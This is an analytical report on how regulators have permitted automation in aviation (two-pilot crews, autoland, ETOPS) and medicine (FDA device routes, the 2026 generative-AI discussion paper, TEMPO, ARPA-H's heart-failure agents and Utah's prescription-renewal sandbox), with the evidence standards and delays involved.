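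In their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* of 2 July 1981, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to hold for the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

The task force had a great deal of operating experience to draw on. In 1980, two-person crews flew about 24% of the American airline fleet and 42% of scheduled passenger departures. No passenger flight by a certificated US airline had a fatal accident that year. The task force also compiled its own list of 230 accidents to American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

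| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Most of the difference in the first row comes from passengers and staff hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s, so it is not strong evidence for smaller crews. The other two rows favor different crew sizes. Three-person crews flew longer routes, so they had more uneventful hours for each take-off and landing. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents occur near airports.

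Based on the rates, about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews. With so few accidents, the 95% interval for their true rate per departure is wide, running from about half the three-person rate to about 1.4 times it. The data therefore rule out a doubling of crew-related accidents, but not an increase of a quarter. McLucas and colleagues fairly called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable, but the data don't support their further judgment that two-person crews were "at least as safe".

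The result also depended on which accidents were counted. An earlier FAA study had excluded accidents that the crew could not have influenced, and found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. The task force reapplied the same criteria, removed 50 more accidents, and found a slightly but not significantly higher rate for two-person crews. Boeing and the unions had each produced studies that favoured their own side.

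Some evidence supported a third crew member. In a set of near misses that three-person crews reported and had time to avoid, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is roughly what one would expect with three people looking out of the window, but nobody could say how often the two pilots alone would have seen the other aircraft in time. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude more often. The task force gave this little weight because the reports were voluntary and often did not state the crew size.

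The unions also objected to the certification tests. They said the FAA had not measured mental workload, used ordinary airline pilots, tried worst-case scenarios or compared two-person and three-person crews in full-flight simulators. The DC-9-80 had flown more than 1,000 test hours, and FAA staff took part in 40% of them. Test crews had also flown simulated airline schedules through busy airspace by day and night. But the pilots' union read the flight logs, found numerous errors even though the workload was low, and asked how many more there would be when the workload was high.

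McLucas and colleagues answered that nobody had an accepted objective measure of workload, so comparing the new cockpit with an earlier DC-9's was the best method available. They still recommended adding airline pilots to the certification teams and testing combinations of broken equipment, since airlines may legally dispatch an aircraft with some items out of order. They thought distractions should be kept out of the cockpit, whatever the size of the crew. The unions won several changes for future aircraft but did not get the certificate reopened.

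The burden of proof strongly influenced the outcome. Two-person crews had already made more than 19 million departures, so the unions effectively had to show that a third person would make flying safer, and they couldn't do that with the data. For one-pilot airliners, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof.

United's pilots accepted two-person crews on the 737 in August 1981, six weeks after the report. The timing suggests that the report helped, but money mattered too. The FAA's historian cited an estimate that a third pilot could cost an airline $200,000 a year per aircraft. The government had recently opened airlines to competition, and an official of the United pilots' group said the extra pilot put them at a serious disadvantage.

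Two-person crews then spread quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) counted 39 two-crew jets in commercial service in 1965 and 2,457 at the end of 1983. Routine use, defined as half of American airline departures, began some time after 1980, at least 15 years after permission. Contracts caused part of that delay. The long life of aircraft caused much of the rest, because airlines kept flying the three-person planes they already owned while the FAA approved new types for two pilots.

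### Landing without seeing the runway

Automatic landing had a shorter political history than the removal of the flight engineer, but it was technically harder. The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 to help aircraft land in fog. *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945) described the work as a long-term effort that would not help airlines for several years. One of the unit's aircraft made its first fully automatic approach and landing on 11 November 1954, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*, an account by a former member of the unit. By about 1959 the unit's head was reporting extensive test flights in all weathers (Charnley, in *Blind Landing*).

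By then the equipment could land an aircraft, but it had a single channel, meaning one chain of sensors, computer and controls. If any part failed when the aircraft was just above the runway in thick fog, the pilot might have no time to take over and no view of the runway. That risk was unacceptable on an airliner, though it may have been tolerable on a military aircraft.

A second channel allows the system to detect a fault, because the two channels' outputs differ, but the system can't necessarily tell which one is wrong, so it disconnects and the pilot lands by hand. With three channels, the system can follow the two that agree and finish the landing. Brown and Gurney wrote in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* that when pilots could see less than 400 metres along the runway, regulators had generally required a system that could keep working after a failure. The Hawker Siddeley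 Trident, built for British European Airways, met that requirement with three channels.

Full approval would have taken longer than airlines were willing to wait, so regulators divided the problem into categories. Category 1 lets the pilot descend to 200 feet before seeing the runway, and Category 2 to 100 feet. Category 3 covers lower heights and is subdivided by visibility. Ferrier (2024), in *Blind Faith*, describes the categories as a way to put the equipment into service while engineers kept improving it.

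The Trident gained approval for automatic landing in stages. On 3 June 1965 the British regulator approved a two-channel system for the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose to soften the touchdown. A week later 80 passengers flew into Heathrow on the first scheduled flight to use it, according to the journal note *Ear-to-ground* (1965). The weather was fair, and the pilots could see the runway throughout. By early 1971 the Trident fleet had clearance for automatic landings in Category 2 weather, on the evidence of many landings by test aircraft. The airline was also using flight recorders on its Tridents to collect evidence for Category 3, according to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971).

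Approval for the first level of Category 3 came in 1972. It allowed landings with 200 metres of visibility and a decision height of 12 feet, according to a chronology in *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a pilots' forum discussion. At that height a pilot gets at most a glimpse of the runway before touching down. Approval for even lower visibility followed in 1975.

Measuring how far down the runway and how hard an aircraft touches down on each landing is much more informative than counting accidents. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 landings without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. Suppose the touchdown points follow a bell curve centered on the target, with a standard deviation of 300 feet, and any landing within 1,500 feet of the target is safe. A landing outside those limits is more than five standard deviations from the average, which happens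 about once in 1.7 million landings. A few thousand landings are enough to measure the standard deviation well.

The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far outside the range the engineers have observed. It also doesn't account for a computer that fails during the descent. The backup channels had to cover that risk, so the case for automatic landing combined measured accuracy with an analysis of failures. A regulator evaluating other software could save years in the same way if the software's near misses can be measured as well as its disasters.

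The length of the approval delay depends on which milestone counts as capability. The first automatic landing was in 1954, and permission to land in fog came 18 years later. But approval took almost no time once the Trident could be shown to be both accurate and protected against failures. The definition used here counts from that later point, though a forecaster watching the 1954 flight would have cared about the full 18 years. Most of that time was spent meeting the evidence standard rather than waiting for officials to review the results.

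Osder (1967), in *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's*, thought technology no longer set the pace. He noted that equipment makers had already performed thousands of automatic landings, and said the main obstacles were operating procedures, cost, reliability and attitudes. He worked for Sperry, which made autopilots, and wrote before the Trident was cleared to land in fog. But his own examples include hard engineering problems. Monitoring circuits meant to make a system safer could be more complicated than the parts they monitored, and every added part could fail.

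Airports were another cause of delay. Automatic landings in fog need accurate radio beams from the ground, and the forum chronology dates the first British equipment to meet the Category 3 standard to 1968. Airlines could not fix this by themselves. Osder observed that a company whose aircraft already had radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, would rather see airports level the land in front of the runway than install a rival radar system.

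Pilots' attitudes may have mattered more in the United States. In 1961 the FAA was developing a cockpit display that would show the runway's outline while the pilot kept control. It also sent an aircraft to Britain for a three-month trial of the automatic system. Ferrier writes that the results convinced the agency, though it kept working on its own display for some time. European airlines had more to gain from automatic landing because Europe had more fog.

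A Caravelle operated by the French airline Air Inter made the first commercial landing in real Category 3 weather on 9 January 1969, three years before the Trident had permission to land in such conditions. The forum chronology dates French approval to March 1967, while *Trident Autoland*, another discussion on the same forum, dates operational approval to November 1968. The two sources also differ on how much backup the Caravelle had, so it isn't clear whether French regulators accepted less evidence or received it sooner.

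Claims about the first automatic landing with passengers range from 1965 to 1969, depending on whether the system handled only the flare or the whole landing, and whether the plane landed in fog. Routine use is just as hard to date. Automatic landings in fog were part of normal Trident operations by the mid-1970s, but most landings take place in weather that lets pilots land by hand.

The early equipment also caused damage that crash counts would not have shown. Ferrier writes that inaccurate automatic landings were sometimes hard, and links these hard landings to cracks that inspectors found in the wings of some Tridents in the 1970s. The airline scrapped those aircraft because repairs would have cost too much.

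### Two engines over the ocean

American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport unless the FAA authorised otherwise. The limit reflected a belief that two engines were less safe than three or four over long distances, the agency wrote in the Federal Register (2003). In the early 1980s, new jets with very reliable engines weakened that argument. The FAA began letting approved airlines fly them up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988, according to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*. ETOPS is the industry's name for these extended flights.

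Each extension depended on how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K*, which sets the certification standard, normally requires 250,000 hours of engine experience for a given combination of aircraft and engine. For flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, it allows no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Defense Daily reported that the limit for 180 minutes was 0.02 and that the fleet was achieving 0.01 by about 2000.

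A lower shutdown rate can compensate for a longer diversion. At the maximum shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute diversions, the chance that either engine stops in a given hour is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the other stops during the two-hour diversion is also 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 100 million per flight hour. For a three-hour diversion at the stricter rate, it falls to about 1 in 400 million. Contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake could stop both engines, so airlines also had to meet maintenance and operating requirements.

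Airlines could collect this evidence quickly. A twin-engine jet flying 4,000 hours a year logs 8,000 engine-hours, so about 31 aircraft reach 250,000 in a year. Engine shutdowns are also common enough to estimate their rate from that many hours. An engine type with a shutdown rate exactly at the 120-minute limit would average about 12 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. A type with twice that rate would average 25 and have almost no chance of passing.

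The FAA later became willing to accept other evidence. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with 180-minute approval, before its engines had any airline record, so the FAA had to rely on testing and experience with earlier aircraft. *Appendix K* still lets the FAA accept fewer hours when other evidence makes up for the missing ones.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) wrote the policy into regulation 22 years after the first approvals. Until then, airlines flew these routes under an exception to the 60-minute rule, and by about 2000 flights three hours from an airport were routine. Dating permission from the 2007 rule change would therefore put it more than two decades too late.

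## Medicine: how devices that decide without a clinician are cleared

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell most medical devices, including software, that carry more than minimal risk. Since the 1980s, the agency has let some devices make clinical decisions by themselves. Defibrillators decide whether to shock a heart, and insulin pumps decide how much insulin to deliver. Each does one narrow job, and the FDA's rules make a narrow device much easier to approve than a general one.

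### Three routes to the market

Device authorisation is the FDA's permission to market a device for a stated use. A company can get it by one of three routes, and has to prove more if the device is risky or new.

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those similar to a device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device, the "predicate" | 90 days |
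| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | That controls such as specified tests and labels are enough to make the device safe and effective | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, nearly always including a clinical trial | 180 days |

The targets exclude the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions, so the real wait is often longer.

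Under the 510(k) route, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It can use different technology if that raises no different questions of safety. Many applications include no clinical trial, and a De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later ones, so the first company pays for a trial and its rivals may not have to. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices go through 510(k), according to American Hospital Association figures in 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The association complains that the route limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at once.

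"Intended use" means what the maker says the device is for and which patients it should be used on. All three routes depend on it, because the FDA can't judge whether a device is effective without knowing what it is supposed to do. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who used to work at the FDA, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor". It could, however, authorise software that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure.

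A general system would also need far more evidence if its maker had to prove each use separately. The trial of one eye-screening device, described below, included 198 patients with the disease it screens for. At that rate, software covering 500 diseases would need about 100,000 patients with those diseases, and many of the diseases would be rare.

### Software that escapes review

Some software that advises doctors needs no authorisation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as records and guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

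In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions strictly. Software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally counted as a device. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026, saying it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

That change helps companies that sell advice, but it doesn't help autonomous use, because the exemption requires a professional who can check the reasoning. A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug and shows a doctor why may need no FDA review. If the same program sends the prescription to a pharmacy by itself, it fails the last two conditions.

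Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". These tools handle paperwork or help clinicians follow established guidelines. They may earn money and win doctors' trust, but their makers have little reason to run the trials that autonomous use would require.

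### Devices that took over a decision

Six earlier devices show what regulators have accepted as proof, and how little a permission can change.

| Device | Decision it took over | Permission | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated defibrillators | Whether to shock a heart | 1980s | Common in public places, but bystanders seldom use them |
| AutoPap | Which cervical smears no person needs to read | 1998 | Laboratories preferred machines that assist a human reader |
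| Sedasys | How to adjust a sedative during a procedure | 2013 | Withdrawn in 2016 |
| MiniMed 670G | How much background insulin to give | 2016 | Automated dosing became standard care |
| IDx-DR | Whether a diabetic patient needs an eye specialist | 2018 | Slow uptake |
| ChestLink | Which chest X-rays are normal | 2022, in Europe | Little sign of routine use |

Automated defibrillators read the heart's rhythm themselves, a task that once required a doctor or paramedic. Their makers test them mainly on libraries of recorded rhythms. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that a device detect more than 90% of at least 200 recordings of the main shockable rhythm, and withhold a shock for more than 99% of at least 100 normal ones. By the 3/n rule, a device that makes no errors on 100 normal rhythms could still give wrong shocks at a rate of up to 3%. That risk is tolerable because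 people attach the device only to someone who has collapsed, and most such patients will die without a shock. Regulators accept emergency landing systems in small aircraft for the same reason.

Field trials then measured survival. In Seattle in the 1980s, 84 of 276 patients (30%) survived when firefighters used an automated defibrillator, compared with 44 of 228 (19%) when firefighters gave only basic resuscitation until paramedics arrived. That comparison was not randomised. A later trial randomly assigned hundreds of public sites to train volunteers in resuscitation, with or without defibrillators. In results published in 2004, 30 of 128 patients (23%) survived at sites with the devices, compared with 15 of 107 (14%) at the others.

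States also had to change their laws so that untrained people could use the devices without fear of being sued, and all of them had done so by about 2001. Yet bystanders applied a defibrillator in only 2.1% of the 13,769 out-of-hospital cardiac arrests that North American researchers studied in the following decade. Most arrests happen at home, where there is rarely a device.

The FDA later tightened its evidence standards for these defibrillators. Companies had brought them to market through 510(k), but after about 72,000 malfunction reports in under ten years, the agency began requiring premarket approval in 2015. Forecasters therefore can't assume that evidence standards will only loosen.

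American laboratories employ technicians to check cervical smears for abnormal cells. In 1995 the FDA allowed a machine called AutoPap to select slides for a second look after a technician had called them normal. In 1998 it allowed AutoPap to screen slides before technicians did. The machine ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and the lowest-ranked, up to 25% of the total, did not need a human reader. In the supporting trial, 25,124 slides from five laboratories went through both ordinary reading and the AutoPap process, and the AutoPap process found at least as many abnormal slides.

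The machine could save at most a quarter of the reading. Many laboratories instead chose a rival system, approved in 2003, that showed technicians which parts of a slide to examine. But a British trial with more than 73,000 women found in 2011 that machine-assisted reading detected 8% fewer serious precancerous changes than manual reading. Tests for the virus that causes cervical cancer have since replaced many smears.

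Sedasys, a machine made by a Johnson & Johnson company, sedated patients with propofol during a colonoscopy or a similar examination. Propofol's label says only people trained in general anaesthesia should give it, but the doctor doing the examination and a nurse could use Sedasys. The machine reduced or stopped the drug if the patient's oxygen or breathing fell, or if the patient stopped responding to prompts.

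The company ran a randomised trial with 1,000 patients. Deaths under sedation are too rare to count in a trial of that size, so the main measure combined how far and for how long each patient's oxygen dropped. Patients on Sedasys scored about a quarter as high as the others. Like the touchdown measurements for automatic landing, this measure let the company learn about a rare disaster from something that happens often. But the comparison group had ordinary sedatives, not propofol given by an anaesthetist, so the trial couldn't show whether the machine was as safe as the specialist it might replace.

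An advisory panel voted 8–2 in 2009 to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine. The FDA refused in 2010, the company appealed, and the FDA approved it in May 2013, about five years after the application. Hospitals could use it only for healthy adults and light to moderate sedation, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. Many American doctors preferred deeper sedation, and anaesthetists opposed the machine, which reportedly cost about $150 per procedure when their own services could cost $2,000. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

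**Insulin.** The MiniMed 670G adjusted background insulin every five minutes, using readings from a sensor under the skin. Users still had to enter what they ate. Its main trial followed 124 people with type 1 diabetes for three months at home, with no control group. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar in 12,389 patient-days. That is only 34 patient-years, so the result is still compatible with a rate of one episode per patient every 11 years. The FDA approved the device in September 2016, about three months after the application.

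The route then got easier. In December 2019 a competitor's dosing software came through De Novo, which created a predicate for later devices. This allowed the FDA to clear SmartAdjust, the first such software for type 2 diabetes, through 510(k) in 2024, after a study in which patients' blood sugar improved without serious harm from the software. Some early users gave up on the MiniMed's automatic mode, but the technology caught on. It probably helped that these pumps took over a decision patients had been making themselves many times a day, so nobody lost a fee.

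**Eye disease.** IDx-DR photographs the retina in a primary-care clinic and decides, without a doctor reading the image, whether a patient with diabetes has eye damage that needs a specialist. Before its trial, the company set minimum accuracy rates of 85% for detecting disease and 82.5% for ruling it out. It then enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the software's results with an expert reading centre's, which were based on better images. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software detected disease in 173 of the 198 who had it (87%) and ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not (90%).

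The FDA granted the De Novo request in April 2018. It accepted a device that missed one case in eight largely because many people with diabetes don't get their yearly eye examination. The trial needed only a few hundred patients because the disease is common, unlike serious harm from prescription renewals.

American clinics had no dedicated billing code for automated retinal readings until 2021. By mid-2023, one very large database of insurance claims contained only about 15,000 for the test, in a country with some 38 million diabetics. The database does not cover everyone, but even several times that number would be tiny compared with the number of diabetics.

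European companies get approval from private certifying bodies designated by governments. In 2022 one of these bodies certified ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, to issue reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Danish researchers then tested it on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients, without letting the results affect their care. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images and reported 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal.

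The software would have removed only about 8% of the radiologists' workload. It would have reported 130 images as normal, of which 10 (7.7%) were abnormal. Most of the misses were minor, and the radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities, so the software may well have been safer than the radiologists. But European radiation law also requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each X-ray, including evaluating the result. The product's certificate does not settle who may take that responsibility.

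### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

Most of these devices produce a number or one of a few possible answers, whereas generative AI can produce almost any text. Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But in September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI. The FDA seems not to have authorised one between then and early December.

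The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc suggests how both sides could believe they are right. UpDoc's software tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings by voice or text, and fixed calculations produce the next dose. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. If a language model runs the conversation, it may never choose a dose, and the FDA may not count the product as a generative device.

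Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from UpDoc's patents. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, was unsure in June whether the announcement concerned this clearance or a newer one. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device 85 days later, on 23 December. The predicate was an existing insulin-dosing program, and the summary lists only software and usability tests, with no clinical study.

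The clearance also included a predetermined change control plan, a list of future changes that the FDA approves in advance. UpDoc can add new insulins or languages without applying again, as long as the dosing calculations stay the same. Such plans solve the problem of evidence going out of date with each software update, but only for changes that a company can foresee and test. A replacement language model that reasons differently would be much harder to describe in advance.

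Clinicians using UpDoc approve a dosing rule once and don't check each dose. That is close to autonomous use, although the software has very little discretion. This approach is probably the fastest way to get a conversational product past the FDA, and the speed depends on keeping the language model out of dosing decisions.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* set out how the agency might evaluate devices that rely more heavily on generative AI, and asked for comments by 19 October. The discussion paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) is the fullest public account.

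The FDA used to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency says the range for generative AI may be too large for this method. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), by Warraich and two FDA colleagues, had already called for special ways to evaluate language models.

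The first step is to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function operates, from giving general information, through telling someone what to do and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own would rank lower than software that starts clot-busting treatment for a stroke on its own. Advice alone can also rank high, such as advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

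The second step is benchmarking, a large set of standard tests on the finished product, not just on the language model inside it. The paper lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Sending every patient to hospital would count as a failure, as would sending too few. Another language model could grade the answers if it were independent of the company and of the developer of the product's language model.

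This is close to an examination for doctors, and examinations are less reliable for programs than for people. Public tests may also have leaked into the model's training data. The FDA therefore adds a third step, clinical confirmation, and describes five ways to do it, in rising order of rigour. Take software that adjusts blood-pressure drugs:

1. The company runs it on old patient records and checks the doses.
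2. It runs on current patients, but nobody treating them sees its answers.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
4. Clinicians judge how it handles real cases.
5. Patients use it in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

A company with a riskier device would have to go further up this list. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA has not said which parts of the grid would need which tests, or how the grid fits the existing risk classes for devices. A company building an autonomous product therefore still can't look up what it has to prove, and a forecaster can't estimate when such a product will be capable enough to meet the requirements.

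The capability date could also move by years depending on what the FDA compares the software with. The paper suggests either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Suppose the median doctor agrees with the panel in 90% of cases and the software agrees in 92%. The software would beat the median doctor but could still fail if the FDA wanted 95% agreement with the panel.

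### Monitoring after release

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Of the paper's questions, this one matters most for timing. Companies might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do some of this monitoring.

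Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange, because a trial before launch tests only one version and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has an obvious interest, but its statistical point is sound. A trial of 3,000 patients with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, a product with 30,000 users a month would harm about 15 people in its first month. Good monitoring might catch the problem quickly, but only after those people had been harmed.

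Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with the proposal. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks monitoring rules may need new legal powers. If she is right, the proposal may shorten the permission lag much less than its wording suggests.

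Many companies also build on a language model that its developer can change without their consent. The FDA asks how these companies should detect such changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite, though filing would not authorise a model for any use.

The paper offers no separate framework for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software. It proposes testing whether they detect tool failures and whether they stop for a person before doing something irreversible. The second test suits supervised software, but it's less clear how an autonomous prescriber could pass it, since its purpose is to send prescriptions without stopping for anyone.

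### The comments and the guidance to come

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight that increases with risk.

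Device makers also disagree with the medical profession. After a 2024 advisory meeting, the industry group AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a later consultation on AI monitoring, MedTech Dive reported that industry groups opposed universal requirements after launch, while patients wanted more reporting. Companies would like lighter trials, then, but not all of them want the monitoring that would have to replace them.

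The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The same plan includes finalising general guidance on AI devices, which the agency published in draft in January 2025. If the generative AI guidance takes as long to finalise, it would arrive around 2029.

Companies don't have to wait for the FDA's guidance. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to produce the main guidance. But it was already approving change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. The first autonomous generative device could likewise come before the guidance, if a company is willing to negotiate its own evidence standard. Guidance probably matters more for the companies that follow.

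### Reaching patients before authorisation

In *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA announced that it might choose not to enforce certain rules for a few selected devices, including the requirement for authorisation before marketing and the usual rules for research on patients. The devices must serve patients in ACCESS, a payment programme run by Medicare, the federal insurer for older people. ACCESS pays for measurable improvements in conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression.

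The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets strict limits on the exemption. A device must not pose a potential for serious risk and must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. Companies have to collect data on how patients fare, share it with the agency and eventually apply for authorisation. They can't use the exemption to sell the product outside ACCESS. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

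The pilot began taking applications on 2 January 2026, and the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) named Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July, 201 days later. Dexcom's programme combines glucose readings with AI-generated advice, and the FDA said it had not yet evaluated whether the device was effective for that use. UpDoc's full 510(k) review took less than half as long as this selection, so skipping authorisation may not save time for a narrow product with a good predicate.

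Three more participants had joined TEMPO by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health), and two of the four products use generative AI. Limbic's voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to patients with depression or anxiety. Cadence's software helps doctors and nurses adjust blood-pressure drugs. So generative devices can reach Medicare patients before the FDA has authorised any. Clinicians supervise the treatment, so selection for TEMPO does not permit autonomous use, but data from the pilot could bring that permission closer.

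### A heart-failure agent in 39 months

The most ambitious attempt to get an autonomous clinical agent authorised is ADVOCATE, a $62.7 million programme led by Warraich at ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds high-risk health research. The programme is paying three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, to build agents that look after heart-failure patients between appointments. The agents would do what a cardiologist can do by phone, such as raising a dose or judging whether a patient is getting worse, and would do some of it autonomously.

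A Stanford team is building separate software to monitor the agents for unsafe recommendations. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in health systems, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will independently evaluate the results. Warraich expects the supervisory software to be the harder part.

The companies must send the FDA an application within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Fierce Healthcare reported that the whole project, including authorisation, should take 39 months, and that ARPA-H planned to choose the teams in June 2026. On that schedule, applications are due around the middle of 2028 and authorisation by about September 2029. ARPA-H also plans to drop some teams after the first year.

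The companies in ADVOCATE have two advantages over earlier applicants. The FDA is helping to work out the evidence standard while they build the product, and ARPA-H can reimburse the FDA for its work. But the plan leaves only about 15 months between application and authorisation. A De Novo review could be completed in that time, though Sedasys took about five years.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, says autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. The companies may respond by giving the language model less freedom. In UpDoc's design, rules written by clinicians check every action the conversational software proposes, so the FDA may regard its agent as much like the insulin product the agency has already cleared. This design would make authorisation by 2029 more likely but limit how much of a cardiologist's judgment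 the agent could replace.

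## Medicine: letting software prescribe

Software that prescribes by itself may need two permissions, because the FDA controls which devices a company can sell and each state controls who can practise medicine. A state can also punish anyone who prescribes without a licence.

Doctronic went to the state of Utah first. Its executives regard prescription renewal as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA could reasonably disagree, since its exemption for advisory software covers only products whose advice a health professional can check. The agency has indicated it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration. But Doctronic's Utah contract makes the company responsible for getting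 any federal permission it needs, so a change in FDA policy could stop the pilot even if it goes well.

### How Utah set its rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend rules for companies testing AI in any industry. The office signs a contract in which the state promises not to punish conduct it would otherwise treat as illegal, but the office does not license the software.

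In its contract with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division agrees not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice when the company's software renews prescriptions. The division also agrees not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. A licensed person can therefore be the named prescriber while the software makes the decision. This arrangement may also help Doctronic comply with the federal rule that pharmacists dispense only on a licensed practitioner's prescription, which Utah cannot waive.

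The contract also drops some telehealth duties, including keeping a medical record and making it available to the patient. Patients keep their right to sue.

Either side can end the contract at any time and for any reason. The 12-month term began in late October 2025, about ten weeks before the service launched in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still running in mid-November 2026, which suggests that the state granted the one extension the contract allows. The extension could last until October 2027. To continue after that, Doctronic would need a new agreement or a change in the law.

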